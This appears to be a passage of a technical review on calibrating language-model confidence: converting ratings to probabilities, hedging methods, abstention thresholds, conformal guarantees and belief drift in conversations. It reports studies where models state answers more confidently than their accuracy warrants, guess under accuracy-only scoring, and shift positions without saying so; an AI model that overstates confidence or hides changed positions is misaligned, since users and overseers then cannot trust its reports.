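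Rounding alone could produce some of these failures. An honest agent that believes 55% in some cases and 65% in others, reports both as 60%, and acts only when it believes 65% would fail the first condition, as in the example. Random variation between the two conversations would also leave information in the decision that the reported number lacks. Rounding matters particularly for ordinal ratings because a five-level scale is very coarse and omits information whenever the model's decision threshold falls within a level. Failing the test therefore shows that the stored number is incomplete, but doesn't establish that the model misreports what it believes.

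Stated probabilities did less well when tested for consistency with one another. The probability that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities given each possible test result, weighted by how likely each result is. The models usually broke this rule by much more than a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities did. Models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably do well on this consistency test. A system that stores several related probabilities from one model should therefore check that they are consistent, even if each is a decent guide to what the model will do.

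### Agreement ratings about the model itself

Models' ratings of their own character are much weaker guides to their behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave models two standard questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on self-regulation. Twelve instruction-tuned models then did tasks adapted from psychology. The tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, social bias, honesty about what the models knew, and whether they gave in to a user who disagreed.

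About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, well above the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the ratings probably do relate to behaviour in some way. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected by chance, so the relation isn't the one the ratings' wording suggests. Three of the largest models did better, with 64% of links in the expected direction for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, though only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance.

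A prompt that told models to be agreeable strongly raised their ratings of their own agreeableness but had no measurable effect on how often they gave in to the user. The ratings were also quite stable, because later training had made them vary 40 to 45% less from one attempt to the next. The consistency of a rating is therefore poor evidence that it predicts how a model will behave.

Han and colleagues judged the models by human patterns, so they could have missed consistent behavior that psychologists have no reason to expect. Even so, a developer who stores a model's "strongly agree" with "I am careful with facts" has very little evidence of how the model will behave. Stated probabilities about patients were much better evidence of behavior, perhaps because the question and the decision concerned the same event.

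### Asking people for a rating or a probability

Survey researchers met this problem with people long ago, since they often want to know what respondents expect to buy, earn or lose. *Measuring Expectations* (2004), by the economist Charles Manski, makes the best-known case for asking respondents directly for probabilities. Two people who both choose "fairly likely" may have quite different chances in mind, whereas a stated 70% has a fixed meaning. Researchers can check whether a person's probabilities are consistent with one another and compare them with what later happens, but they have to convert ratings into probabilities before they can do either.

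Manski showed in 1990 that a coarse answer reveals little even when people know their own probabilities exactly. Suppose everyone knows their probability of buying a car this year and says "yes" if it is at least 50%. If 40% say yes, the share who buy could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. It would be 20% if every "yes" meant 50% and every "no" meant 0%, and nearly 70% if every "yes" meant 100% and every "no" meant just under 50%. Five levels with known boundaries at 20, 40, 60 and 80% would narrow the range to 20 points. But a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" has no known boundaries, and each person may place them differently.

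Researchers trying to forecast car sales faced this problem in the 1960s. The economist Thomas Juster found that asking people to rate their chance of buying a car on an eleven-step scale predicted purchases better than the usual questions about intentions. Many buyers had said they did not intend to buy a car. Someone with a 30% chance of buying will reasonably answer "no" when asked if they intend to, but about three in ten such people then buy one.

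People round their probabilities to multiples of 5 or 10, much as models do, and they answer 50 far more often than nearby numbers. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in 1999 that many people who answer 50 are using "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea. Taking those answers literally can badly distort an average. If an event has a 10% chance, and 30% of respondents answer 50 because they don't know while the others answer 10, the average is 22%.

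A follow-up question can clarify what an answer of 50 means. The Health and Retirement Study, a long-running American survey, has asked people who answer 50 whether they think the event is equally likely to happen or not, or are just unsure. A rating scale needs the same question about its middle level, which equal spacing also converts to 0.5. If outcomes are available, a developer can treat answers of 50 as a separate category and count how often the event happens. This works better than placing them between 40 and 60, because the answers of people who are just unsure may not belong there.

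People also often give overconfident probabilities. In their summary of research on human calibration, Ranjan and colleagues note that practice usually helps only somewhat, but that weather forecasters, who see the outcomes every day, are exceptionally well calibrated. In experiments with general-knowledge questions in the 1970s, Fischhoff and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein found overconfidence on hard questions and some underconfidence on easy ones. A conversion learned from a person's easy claims will therefore assign probabilities that are too high to their hard ones, as it does with models.

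Direct comparisons between people and current models are scarce. ffrench-Constant and colleagues had one volunteer answer the questions in *ConfidenceBench*. The volunteer's Brier score was 0.105, almost the same as those of the two best models. However, the volunteer had internet access and a minute per question, and would often have known whether a search had found the answer. The results are also inconsistent, because the volunteer's reported accuracy was 70.5% but the accuracies for the four equally large categories average 66%. Even without these problems, one person would be a weak basis for a claim about people in general.

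The probability a person reports may differ from what they believe. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* explains that nobody can observe beliefs directly, so economists often judge an elicitation method by how well the answers predict actions. They may pay people according to a scoring rule that rewards honest reports, which assumes that people want more money. Asking can also change what a person does next. Researchers can avoid this problem with a model by asking in a fresh conversation, but a person will remember the question.

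### When a rating is enough

Ratings are useful partly because they are convenient. Choosing one of five levels is quick and doesn't require a feel for percentages, so a system can ask for ratings often without annoying its users. Ratings are also enough when the only aim is to decide which claims to check first, because only the order matters. The mathematicians in the conjecture study would have lost almost nothing if ChatGPT had rated its chances as "fair", "good" or "very good".

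Words can even be better calibrated than percentages. In the multilingual study, hedges converted using native speakers' judgments had a lower ECE than percentages, and the same was true in four of the six comparisons by Tao and colleagues. This may be because models so often write numbers such as 90 and 95 that almost any other format expresses lower confidence. However, hedges were worse than percentages at ranking answers in Tao and colleagues' tests.

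A scale can also pair each phrase with a probability. Juster's scale did this with steps such as "probable (7 in 10)", so respondents picked from a list and each answer already had a number. One of the confidence scales for models described earlier works in much the same way. If a system has to store probabilities before it has any outcomes to learn from, starting with such a scale is better than using a formula to convert ratings from an unlabelled five-point scale.

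## Conditioning generated text on the converted rating

A system can use a stored probability to shape what a model writes. It can put the number, or a label for it, in the model's prompt. It can also use the number to make an answer sound more or less sure, choose an action such as searching for documents, or set how much weight one model's answer gets against another's. A well-calibrated number can still have the wrong effect, because the system has to translate it into words or actions and because the number can become outdated as the conversation continues.

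### Belief labels in prompts

One way to give a model a belief is to state it in the prompt. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) does this in simulated social networks of 18 to 42 agents, each run by a language model. One or two persuaders post arguments about a policy, such as a carbon tax, for the other agents to read. Each reader starts with a belief between 0 and 1, which the software converts to a label and then to a sentence in the prompt. The sentence for "leaning agree" begins "You are starting to lean toward agreeing with the statement".

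After each round, the software asks every reader to choose one of seven options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It then turns the belief, which had gone from a number to a phrase, back into a number by giving the options evenly spaced values from 0 to 1 and taking their mean, weighted by token probabilities.

The study has two setups, which cut the range from 0 to 1 differently. With one persuader, there are four labels, with cuts at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and the lowest is "neutral". With two opposing persuaders, there are seven labels of equal width. The table shows the number that comes back if a reader simply picks the option that matches its label:

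| Stored number | Label, one persuader | Comes back as | Label, two persuaders | Comes back as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | neutral | 0.50 | somewhat disagree | 0.17 |
| 0.45 | leaning agree | 0.67 | neutral | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | somewhat agree | 0.83 | leaning agree | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | strongly agree | 1.00 | somewhat agree | 0.83 |

The researchers treated the two cases differently because the starting number measures different things. With one persuader, it measures how close a reader is to that persuader in the network, so a low number means distance rather than disagreement. With two, it measures which persuader the reader is closer to. A stored 0.45 doesn't show which of these it means, so a system that keeps the number but discards the labels and cut points can't reliably recover the phrase.

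With the four labels, every number comes back higher. If the software rewrote the prompt from the latest number each time, 0.45 would become 0.67, then 0.83, then 1, without anyone making an argument. Real agents don't always pick the matching option, so the drift would be less regular.

A similar effect may have inflated the study's results for one persuader. In the four sparser networks, the beliefs of 69% to 83% of readers, depending on the model, rose by at least 0.10 over ten rounds. Yet seeing more of the persuader's messages had almost no association with how a reader's belief changed next. Labels that push beliefs upwards would help to explain both findings, but they can't be the whole explanation, because reversing the persuader's statement also reversed the trend for GPT-4.1 in a smaller test. The results for two persuaders are more convincing, because the labels used there are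 symmetrical and each side's messages moved readers in the expected direction in all four models.

Labels also lose differences within a level and exaggerate differences at its edges. With one persuader, 0.31 and 0.49 produce the same sentence, while 0.49 and 0.51 produce different ones. The wording can also add instructions. Only the "neutral" sentence describes the agent as open to different perspectives, so the wording itself may make neutral agents easier to persuade.

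A developer can avoid most of this by using the same set of labels to convert numbers to phrases and phrases to numbers. For example, with the ten equal bands in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, converting a number to a phrase and then to the midpoint of that phrase's band changes the number by at most 0.05.

### Two targets for hedging

Suppose a model gives the same answer in 18 of 20 attempts, but answers with that much agreement are right only 60% of the time. The model's internal confidence, measured by agreement, is 0.9. Wording that matches this confidence would be something like "almost certainly", while wording that matches the accuracy would be closer to "probably". Researchers use "calibrated" or "faithful" for both targets, and a method that brings the wording closer to one can move it further from the other.

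Accuracy is the better target for text that people will act on, because they need to know how often such answers are right. Internal confidence is useful when there are no outcomes to learn from, or when the aim is to check whether a model expresses more confidence than it has internally.

### Training a model to hedge

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's text as calibrated if people who read it make calibrated forecasts about related questions. This definition covers whole paragraphs with many claims, which earlier methods for short answers could not handle.

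Researchers trained Llama 2 7B in two stages. First, they sampled many paragraphs on a topic and had another model summarise them, giving each claim a confidence based on how often it appeared in them. Fine-tuning on these summaries taught Llama to write sentences such as "I estimate a 30% chance of...". Second, they used reinforcement learning, in which a real or simulated reader of Llama's text gave a probability for each possible answer to a question about the topic. The reward was the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer.

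This reward discourages exaggeration. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right and there is one alternative answer, text that leads the reader to say 60% scores −0.67 on average, while text that leads the reader to say 90% scores −0.98. Band and colleagues found that their model was much better calibrated than versions trained only for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific questions and biographies, neither of which were in the training data. Llama 2 7B is now old and weak, but the definition is still useful because it makes the reader's forecast the thing to test.

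### Prompting for internal confidence

Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, aimed at internal confidence instead. They split each response into claims. For every claim, one language model scored how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1, and checked how many of 20 further responses supported the claim. The score for a response is:

F = 1 − average of |decisiveness − internal confidence|

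For example, a response might state one claim flatly (decisiveness 1, confidence 1) and hedge another too much (decisiveness 0.5, confidence 0.9). The gaps are 0 and 0.4, so the score is 0.8. To stop a model from scoring well just because it is usually confident, Liu and colleagues averaged the scores so that every level of confidence counted equally.

They tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without instructions to express uncertainty, average scores ran from 0.36 to 0.54, because the models stated nearly everything decisively. With the best of four simple prompts for each set, the averages ran from 0.50 to 0.62. The exact wording of the prompt mattered little.

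MetaFaith uses one language model to write a system prompt that instructs another to reflect on its confidence before answering. It improved the score by up to 61%, and human judges preferred its responses to those from a simple prompt 83% of the time.

A model could raise its score by hedging everything moderately, even though such hedging conveys no information. For responses with a single claim, wording everything at a decisiveness of 0.5 would earn 0.75, which is higher than any model's average with the simple prompts. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence is a useful second check. With the simple prompts, it was weak, and across sets of questions it was clearly positive for only 2 of the 16 models.

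Methods designed for accuracy did not reliably help with this target. Temperature scaling raised the score in 8 of 16 combinations of model and question set and lowered it in 5. Fact-and-Reflection prompting, in which a model lists facts and reflects on them before giving its confidence, lowered the score in all 16.

### Rewriting an answer to match its accuracy

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, returned to accuracy, with a method that needs no training of the model itself. It edits an answer after the model has written it:

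1. Three small language models each read the answer three times and estimate how confident it sounds. The software fits a beta distribution to the nine estimates.
2. Platt scaling, fitted to questions with known answers, corrects the mean. The width stays the same.
3. The software looks up the five hedging phrases whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.
4. Another model rewrites the answer using those phrases.

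The first step can also start from token probabilities or agreement among 20 sampled answers. Agreement worked best. Averaged over five models, it reduced the expected calibration error of the rewritten text by 45% to 59%, depending on the question set. When the correction came from a different question set, the reduction was 30% to 62%.

These figures measure how models interpret the text, not how people do. The three models that judged the rewritten answers also supplied the values for the phrases, which makes it easier for the text to match its target. Yeh and colleagues compared the three models' interpretations with human ones in separate data, but testing the rewritten answers on people would provide much stronger evidence.

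They also report a measure called "faithfulness", which compares the text with whether the answer was right, not with internal confidence as the score in MetaFaith does. This measure rewards understatement. If a claim has a 90% chance of being right and the parameters of the beta distribution add up to 10, the average penalty is 0.42 when the text conveys 90% but 0.28 when it conveys 75%. The calibration error is therefore better evidence that the method works.

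### Writing the number itself in the prompt

A developer could tell the model that a claim has a probability of 0.7 instead of using a label or phrase. Ideally, the text would sound steadily more certain as the number rose. To test this, a researcher would vary the number from 0.1 to 0.9 in otherwise identical prompts and have readers judge how sure each answer sounded.

Two experiments come fairly close to conditioning generated text on a converted rating. In the number-to-phrase test by Petridis and colleagues, the best models did well, but they had to produce only "a single word or short phrase", which is much easier than keeping a consistent tone throughout an explanation. When Yeh and colleagues gave their editing model the corrected beta distribution directly instead of a list of phrases, the confidence of the rewritten text followed the target much less closely. The editor was a fairly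 small model, gpt-oss-20b, and the parameters of a beta distribution are harder to interpret than "70%", so a stronger model given a plain percentage might do better.

Neither experiment shows whether a full answer changes in proportion to a plain probability. Until a developer has checked this for the model in use, giving it suitable phrases seems safer than giving it a bare number. Changing the model's activations is another option, but it requires access to the weights.

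### Choosing whether to answer, search or ask

A system can also use a stored probability to choose whether to answer immediately, search for documents, or ask the user to clarify the question. Low confidence is a reason not to answer yet, but it doesn't show which of the other two actions would help.

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one scores −2, a search deducts 0.2 and a question to the user deducts 0.3. If p is the probability of being right after an action, the action's expected score is p − 2(1 − p) − d, where d is the deduction for that action.

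A model might have a 50% chance of answering each of two questions correctly, but for different reasons. In the first, the user asks when the Elm Street library closes, and the model isn't sure of the hours. A search would raise the probability to 90%. In the second, the user asks when "the library" closes in a town with two libraries. The model knows both closing times but not which library the user means. Asking the user would raise the probability to 95%.

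| Question | Answer now | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elm Street library | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| "The library" | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.55 |

The stored number is 0.5 in both cases, but the best action is different. The system also needs to estimate how much each action would improve the answer. For instance, it could ask the model whether the question has more than one reading, and record how often searches have corrected wrong answers.

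Overconfidence is especially harmful here because it stops the system from looking for the information that would correct it. If the model reports a 0.9 chance of knowing the Elm Street hours, answering immediately appears to be worth 0.7, more than searching, although its true value is still −0.5. Recalibrating the number before choosing an action would prevent this error, but it would not help with the choice between searching and asking.

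### Combining answers from several models

When several models answer the same question, their stated confidences can serve as weights. Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, developed a method in which two models discuss a question once. Each model gives an answer and a confidence, reads the other's reasoning, and then gives a possibly revised answer and a new confidence. In one version of the experiment, the confidence is the average of three self-reports.

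Because different models use the same ratings differently, the method first applies beta calibration to each model's confidence, using questions with known answers. For each model, it keeps the revised answer only if the discussion raised the model's confidence by more than a learned amount. It then merges the two remaining confidences, c₁ and c₂, where c₁ is the higher:

If the answers agree: c = c₁c₂ ÷ (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂))

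If they disagree: c = c₁(1 − c₂) ÷ (c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁))

With confidences of 0.8 and 0.7, agreement gives 0.90. Disagreement gives 0.63 for the more confident model's answer, which the system then uses.

These formulas treat the models as independent sources of evidence. They aren't independent, because they have just read each other's arguments and may have learned from much of the same text. Elahi and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the combined log odds by a discount fitted to known answers. The fitted discount was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. At that value, if two models give the same answer probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the combined probability is 0.81, barely above the higher of the two. For self-reports, the discount reduced the method's expected calibration error from 0.112 to 0.063.

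The formulas also assume only two possible answers. If there are four and both models are wrong, they will often choose different wrong answers, so agreement is stronger evidence than the formulas imply. Disagreement is weaker evidence for either answer, because both could be wrong. The fitted discount has to compensate for these errors too, so a developer shouldn't reuse 0.65 on a task with a different number of options.

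Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairings of tasks and open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the results for self-reports. AUARC is the average accuracy of the answers a system keeps as it drops the least confident ones. It is given as a change in percentage points from the best single model. The Brier scores were calculated after a final temperature correction for every method.

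| Task | AUARC, ordinary debate | AUARC, merged | Brier, single model | Brier, ordinary debate | Brier, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | −1.5 | +7.6 | 0.149 | 0.169 | 0.133 |
| VAST (stance of a text) | −2.2 | +7.8 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| EZStance (stance of a text) | −5.1 | +2.7 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.224 |
| HatEval (hate speech) | −8.4 | +1.4 | 0.241 | 0.246 | 0.234 |
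| MMLU (college subjects) | +8.4 | +4.0 | 0.237 | 0.214 | 0.223 |

Merging gave better confidence scores than the best single model on every task, and better scores than ordinary debate on every task except MMLU. The answers improved less, with F1 scores changing by between −0.9 and +3.4 points compared with the best single model. The method is therefore more useful for deciding which answers to trust than for getting more of them right. The experiment didn't test adding more models or rounds, either of which would make the shared evidence harder to discount.

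### Why a stored belief goes stale

A system may store a belief at the start of a conversation and keep using it later, when the model might give a different rating. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* measured such changes by asking models the same questions before and after a task. Some models debated moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds, or faced another model trying to persuade them. Others read long political texts or researched a topic online.

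GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases after a debate, and in 72.7% after another model tried to persuade it with relevant facts. On the 0-to-100 agreement scale, its ratings moved an average of about 29 points away from the original position. Reading changed fewer positions, 13.5% of GPT-5's and 27.2% of Grok 4's. Online research changed only 1.7% of GPT-5's positions. Two models had disagreed on the safety questions, so ordinary questions would probably produce fewer changes than the debates did. Newer models may also change their positions less often.

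Removing the relevant passages from a text may not stop it from shifting a model's position. In a small test, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. When the researchers masked the 10 to 200 sentences closest in meaning to each question, it still did so in 83% to 90% of cases. The general tone of a text, and not only its specific arguments, seems to affect the model's position.

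A model's actions can change independently of its stated positions. The researchers also gave the models tasks in which the choice of action implied a position. After debates, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its stated position in 24.9% of cases but its action in 40%. During persuasion, stated positions shifted mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A system that asks for a new rating after two rounds and then stops could therefore miss much of the change in behaviour.

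A system also cannot rely on the model to say when its position has changed. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, only 0.18% of readers' messages openly reversed a position and 12.4% softened one, although answers to the seven-option question showed much more movement. A system that updates beliefs only from what agents write would miss most of that movement.

Other people's ratings can also change a model's own. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026), 12 models played real participants from an earlier study, using their demographic details and personality scores. Each model rated a political statement from 0 to 4, saw several other people's ratings, and could then revise its own. Eleven of the models moved towards the others' ratings more consistently than the real participants had. The measure probably exaggerates the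 effect. It correlates the change in a model's rating with the gap between the others' ratings and its initial one. An initial rating that is too high by chance tends to make both the change and the gap negative. The researchers also used a high sampling temperature, which adds random variation. Still, a developer who wants an independent rating should collect it before showing the model anyone else's.

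How to refresh a stored belief depends on what it represents. If it is used to predict what the model will write next, the system should ask the model for a new rating within the current conversation. If it is the probability that a claim is true, a rating taken just after the model has lost a debate may reflect persuasion more than evidence. Asking in a fresh conversation, with any new documents but without the arguments, gives a better estimate. If it is the user's belief, only the user can update it.

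## Abstaining when confidence is low

A system that assigns a probability to its answer can withhold the answer when that probability is low. This helps only if the withheld answers are mostly wrong, and how many it should withhold depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

### The decision rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0 and an abstention earns t, a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns p on average, while abstaining earns t. The system should therefore answer when p is above the threshold t.

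Exams more often deduct points for wrong answers than reward blank ones. Subtracting t from all three payoffs and dividing by 1 − t turns one scheme into the other, without changing which action is better:

| Scheme | Right | Abstain | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for abstaining | 1 | t | 0 |
| Penalty for errors | 1 | 0 | −t ÷ (1 − t) |

A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. Conversely, a penalty of L points gives a threshold of t = L ÷ (1 + L). An exam that deducts a quarter of a point has a threshold of 0.2, so a blind guess among five options breaks even on average. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge for language models, also penalises wrong answers relative to abstentions. According to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, its index is 0 when a model is wrong as often as it is right, which corresponds to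 t = 0.5.

The 200 invented answers from earlier show how a bad conversion lowers the score. At t = 0.7, a wrong answer loses 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33 points. Equal spacing converts a 4 to 0.75 and a 5 to 1, so the system gives all 150 answers with those ratings. Of these, 115 are right and 35 are wrong, so the score is 115 − 35 × 2.33 = 33.3. With values learned from recorded outcomes, a 4 becomes 0.65 and a 5 becomes 0.84, so the system gives only the 90 answers rated 5. Of these, 76 are right and 14 are wrong, so the score is 76 − 14 × 2.33 = 43.3.

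The whole difference comes from the answers rated 4, which earn 39 points and lose 49. A developer could easily miss this because 76.7% of the 150 answers are right, which is well above the threshold. The answers rated 5 raise the average enough to hide the loss, so the developer has to apply the threshold to each level separately.

Sixty answers is a small sample, though. If 39 were right, there is still roughly a one-in-five chance that the true accuracy at level 4 is above 0.7. In that case, equal spacing would have led to the better decision by luck.

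### Trading coverage for accuracy

A five-level scale allows only five cuts, apart from never answering. The table gives the total score for each cut at three thresholds, with abstentions scoring 0.

| Levels answered | Coverage | Accuracy | Score, t = 0.5 | Score, t = 0.7 | Score, t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 84.4% | 62 | 43.3 | −50 |
| 4–5 | 75% | 76.7% | 80 | 33.3 | −200 |
| 3–5 | 87.5% | 73.7% | 83 | 21.7 | −285 |
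| 2–5 | 95% | 71.1% | 80 | 6.7 | −360 |
| 1–5 | 100% | 69.0% | 76 | −6.7 | −420 |

Accuracy rises as coverage falls. Answering only at level 5 is the most accurate option, but it is the best one only at t = 0.7. At t = 0.5, the system should also answer at levels 3 and 4, and at t = 0.9 it should never answer. With equally spaced probabilities, the system would still answer at level 5 when t = 0.9 and lose 50 points.

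A short formula gives the average gain per question over always abstaining, on the scale where an abstention earns t:

gain = coverage × (accuracy − t)

For the learned values at t = 0.7, this is 0.45 × 0.144 = 0.065. A system's score is negative when the answers it gives are right less often than t.

The table uses only the order of the levels and the recorded outcomes, so a developer with one fixed threshold can pick the best cutoff level directly, without assigning a probability to any rating. Learned probabilities become useful when the threshold varies, for instance when the same system answers questions about trivia and drug doses, because the same probabilities work for every threshold.

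If the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, the system could give all 138 right answers, withhold the wrong ones, and score 138 points at any threshold. At t = 0.7, the best available cutoff scores less than a third of that.

### Few ratings, few thresholds

When a model's ratings cluster on a few numbers, there are few usable thresholds, even on a scale from 0 to 100. In work at Amazon, described in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had Qwen3-32B label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and give a confidence rating. The model used only eight numbers, and more than half of its ratings were exactly 95.

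Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of predictions gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. A developer who needs 98% accuracy would have to use the second threshold and reject another 16% of all predictions, because the first falls 0.1 percentage points short.

Merdjanovska and colleagues' remedy uses the token probabilities of the digits. If the model writes 95, their method multiplies the probability-weighted average of all possible first digits by ten, then adds the weighted average of the second digits. This gave 630 distinct values instead of eight. Reaching 98% accuracy then required rejecting 28.1%. Across four sets of texts, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and calibration error stayed at about 0.235, so the finer numbers are hardly more informative overall.

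The method also treats the two digits as independent, which can distort the average near a multiple of ten. Suppose a model is evenly split between 89 and 90, so the true average is 89.5. The first digit contributes 85 on average. The second digit then adds 0 if the model writes 90, giving 85, or 9 if it writes 89, giving 94.

In the Amazon example, a cruder fix would have worked about as well: rejecting some predictions with the same rating at random. The two thresholds are separated by 140 predictions that share a rating, and the published accuracies imply that about 95% of these were right. Keeping a random five-sixths of them would give an expected accuracy of 98% with about 26% of all predictions rejected. Users may object to a system that treats identical cases differently, but the lack of a threshold between the two is a smaller problem than the jump in rejections from 23.6% to 39.7%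 suggests.

The payoff rule works even when ratings are coarse. If 95% of the answers with a given rating are right, the system should give all of them when the threshold t is below 0.95 and none when it is above. Thresholds between rating levels matter only to someone who must meet a fixed target for accuracy or coverage. However, coarse ratings prevent the system from separating better answers from worse ones within a level.

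Sparse ratings can also distort comparisons between methods. Researchers often summarise the tradeoff as the area under a curve of accuracy against the share rejected. Some researchers join the available points with straight lines, which counts thresholds that don't exist. When Merdjanovska and colleagues used steps instead, the method based on agreement among four sampled answers fell from 0.808 to 0.683, and from first place to last of five.

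### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk and others have developed since the 1990s, choose a cutoff from checked examples in a way that comes with a mathematical guarantee. For multiple-choice questions, a simple version works like this:

1. Collect n questions with known answers and have the model rate every option.
2. Note the rating of the right option for each question.
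3. Set the cutoff so that the right option reaches it in at least 0.9 × (n + 1) of the n questions.
4. On a new question, keep every option that reaches the cutoff. Answer if exactly one remains, and otherwise abstain.

The options that remain will then include the right one at least 90% of the time, however overconfident the model is. Conformal methods suit ordinal scales because the cutoff depends only on the order of the ratings, so they don't need to be converted into probabilities. When many options share a rating, the cutoff keeps more of them.

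The 90% guarantee applies to all questions together, not separately to those the system answers or to particular topics or users. If the system answers the 40% of questions for which a single option remains, and all of the failures fall among them, 25% of its answers are wrong (10 ÷ 40).

Related methods control the error rate among the given answers. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, describe one that computes a cautious upper limit on the error rate for each candidate threshold, allowing for the number of thresholds it tries. Suppose the developer of the 200-answer system wants to be 95% sure that at most 30% of given answers are wrong. With five cuts to test, each upper limit needs to hold with 99% certainty:

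| Levels answered | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 27% |
| 4–5 | 23% | 32% |

Only the first cut passes, although both observed rates are well under 30%. The guarantee therefore lowers coverage from 75% to 45%. With more checked answers, coverage would fall less.

Both kinds of guarantee assume that the checked questions and future ones are exchangeable, as if they had been split at random from a single pool. Harder questions, a new prompt or an updated model can each break this assumption without warning.

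### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A developer can also tell the model the threshold and let it choose when to abstain. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for the benchmarks companies use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". That corresponds to t = 0, where any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks covered in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier preprint of the work, gave no credit for abstaining.

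Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scores slightly higher for accuracy than GPT-5 mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5 mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

Kalai and colleagues suggest keeping the questions and adding the scoring rule to the prompt. In the 2026 version, the rule gives the model a reward of t for abstaining. The preprint instead uses a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for errors, which sets the same confidence threshold, t. It misprints the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2 instead of 3, and a penalty of 2 would set the threshold at 0.67.

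Penalizing errors is an old idea, but test designers have usually done it without telling the model. The ranking of models then depends on a penalty they weren't given, because a harsher penalty favors more cautious models. If the prompt states the confidence threshold for answering, a single model can in principle be best at every threshold. The model also doesn't need to report a probability, since a developer can compare its accuracy and error rate across thresholds.

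In a case study on SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 at confidence thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below a system that never answers, which means that fewer than 75% and 90%, respectively, of the answers each model gave were right.

The researchers also tested a simple safeguard in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The safeguard made every model look worse under ordinary accuracy scoring, but it improved every model's score at every threshold with the scoring rule in the prompt. Newer models may follow the rule more closely, but the case for changing the scoring doesn't depend on that.

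### Abstaining without following the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows that adding a threshold to a prompt can make a model abstain more even if the model isn't applying the threshold. The main experiments used twelve small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from three training stages of each of four open families. The models answered 500 trivia questions under the rule of Kalai and colleagues, which tells the model to abstain below the threshold and states the reward for abstaining.

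Moon then added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." At t = 0.75, this raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Changing the threshold did almost nothing:

| Models | Extra line | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 | no | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of the 12 | yes | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | no | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
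| Phi-4 (14B) | yes | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | no | 9% | 66% | 67% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | yes | 57% | 79% | 80% | 80% |

When t rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the twelve models' abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and by 5.5 points without it, although it should have risen. Even with no scoring rule in the prompt, the extra line raised abstention from 4% to 54%.

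A model that abstains on 93% of questions at t = 0.5 can't abstain much more at higher thresholds, and a model that gives nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right would be correct to abstain at every threshold. This doesn't explain the result for Phi-4, which could have abstained much more often but whose rate moved by under 3 points. Nor does it explain the results without the extra line, where models made contradictory decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one model did so on 40%. A model might decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a stricter one, which makes no sense unless the threshold itself changes how confident the model is.

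Other changes in wording also affected abstention more than the threshold value did. At t = 0.75, the abstention rate was 24% when the prompt described the rule as a penalty, 10% and 35% under two paraphrases, and 55% when the prompt allowed "I don't know" without mentioning a threshold.

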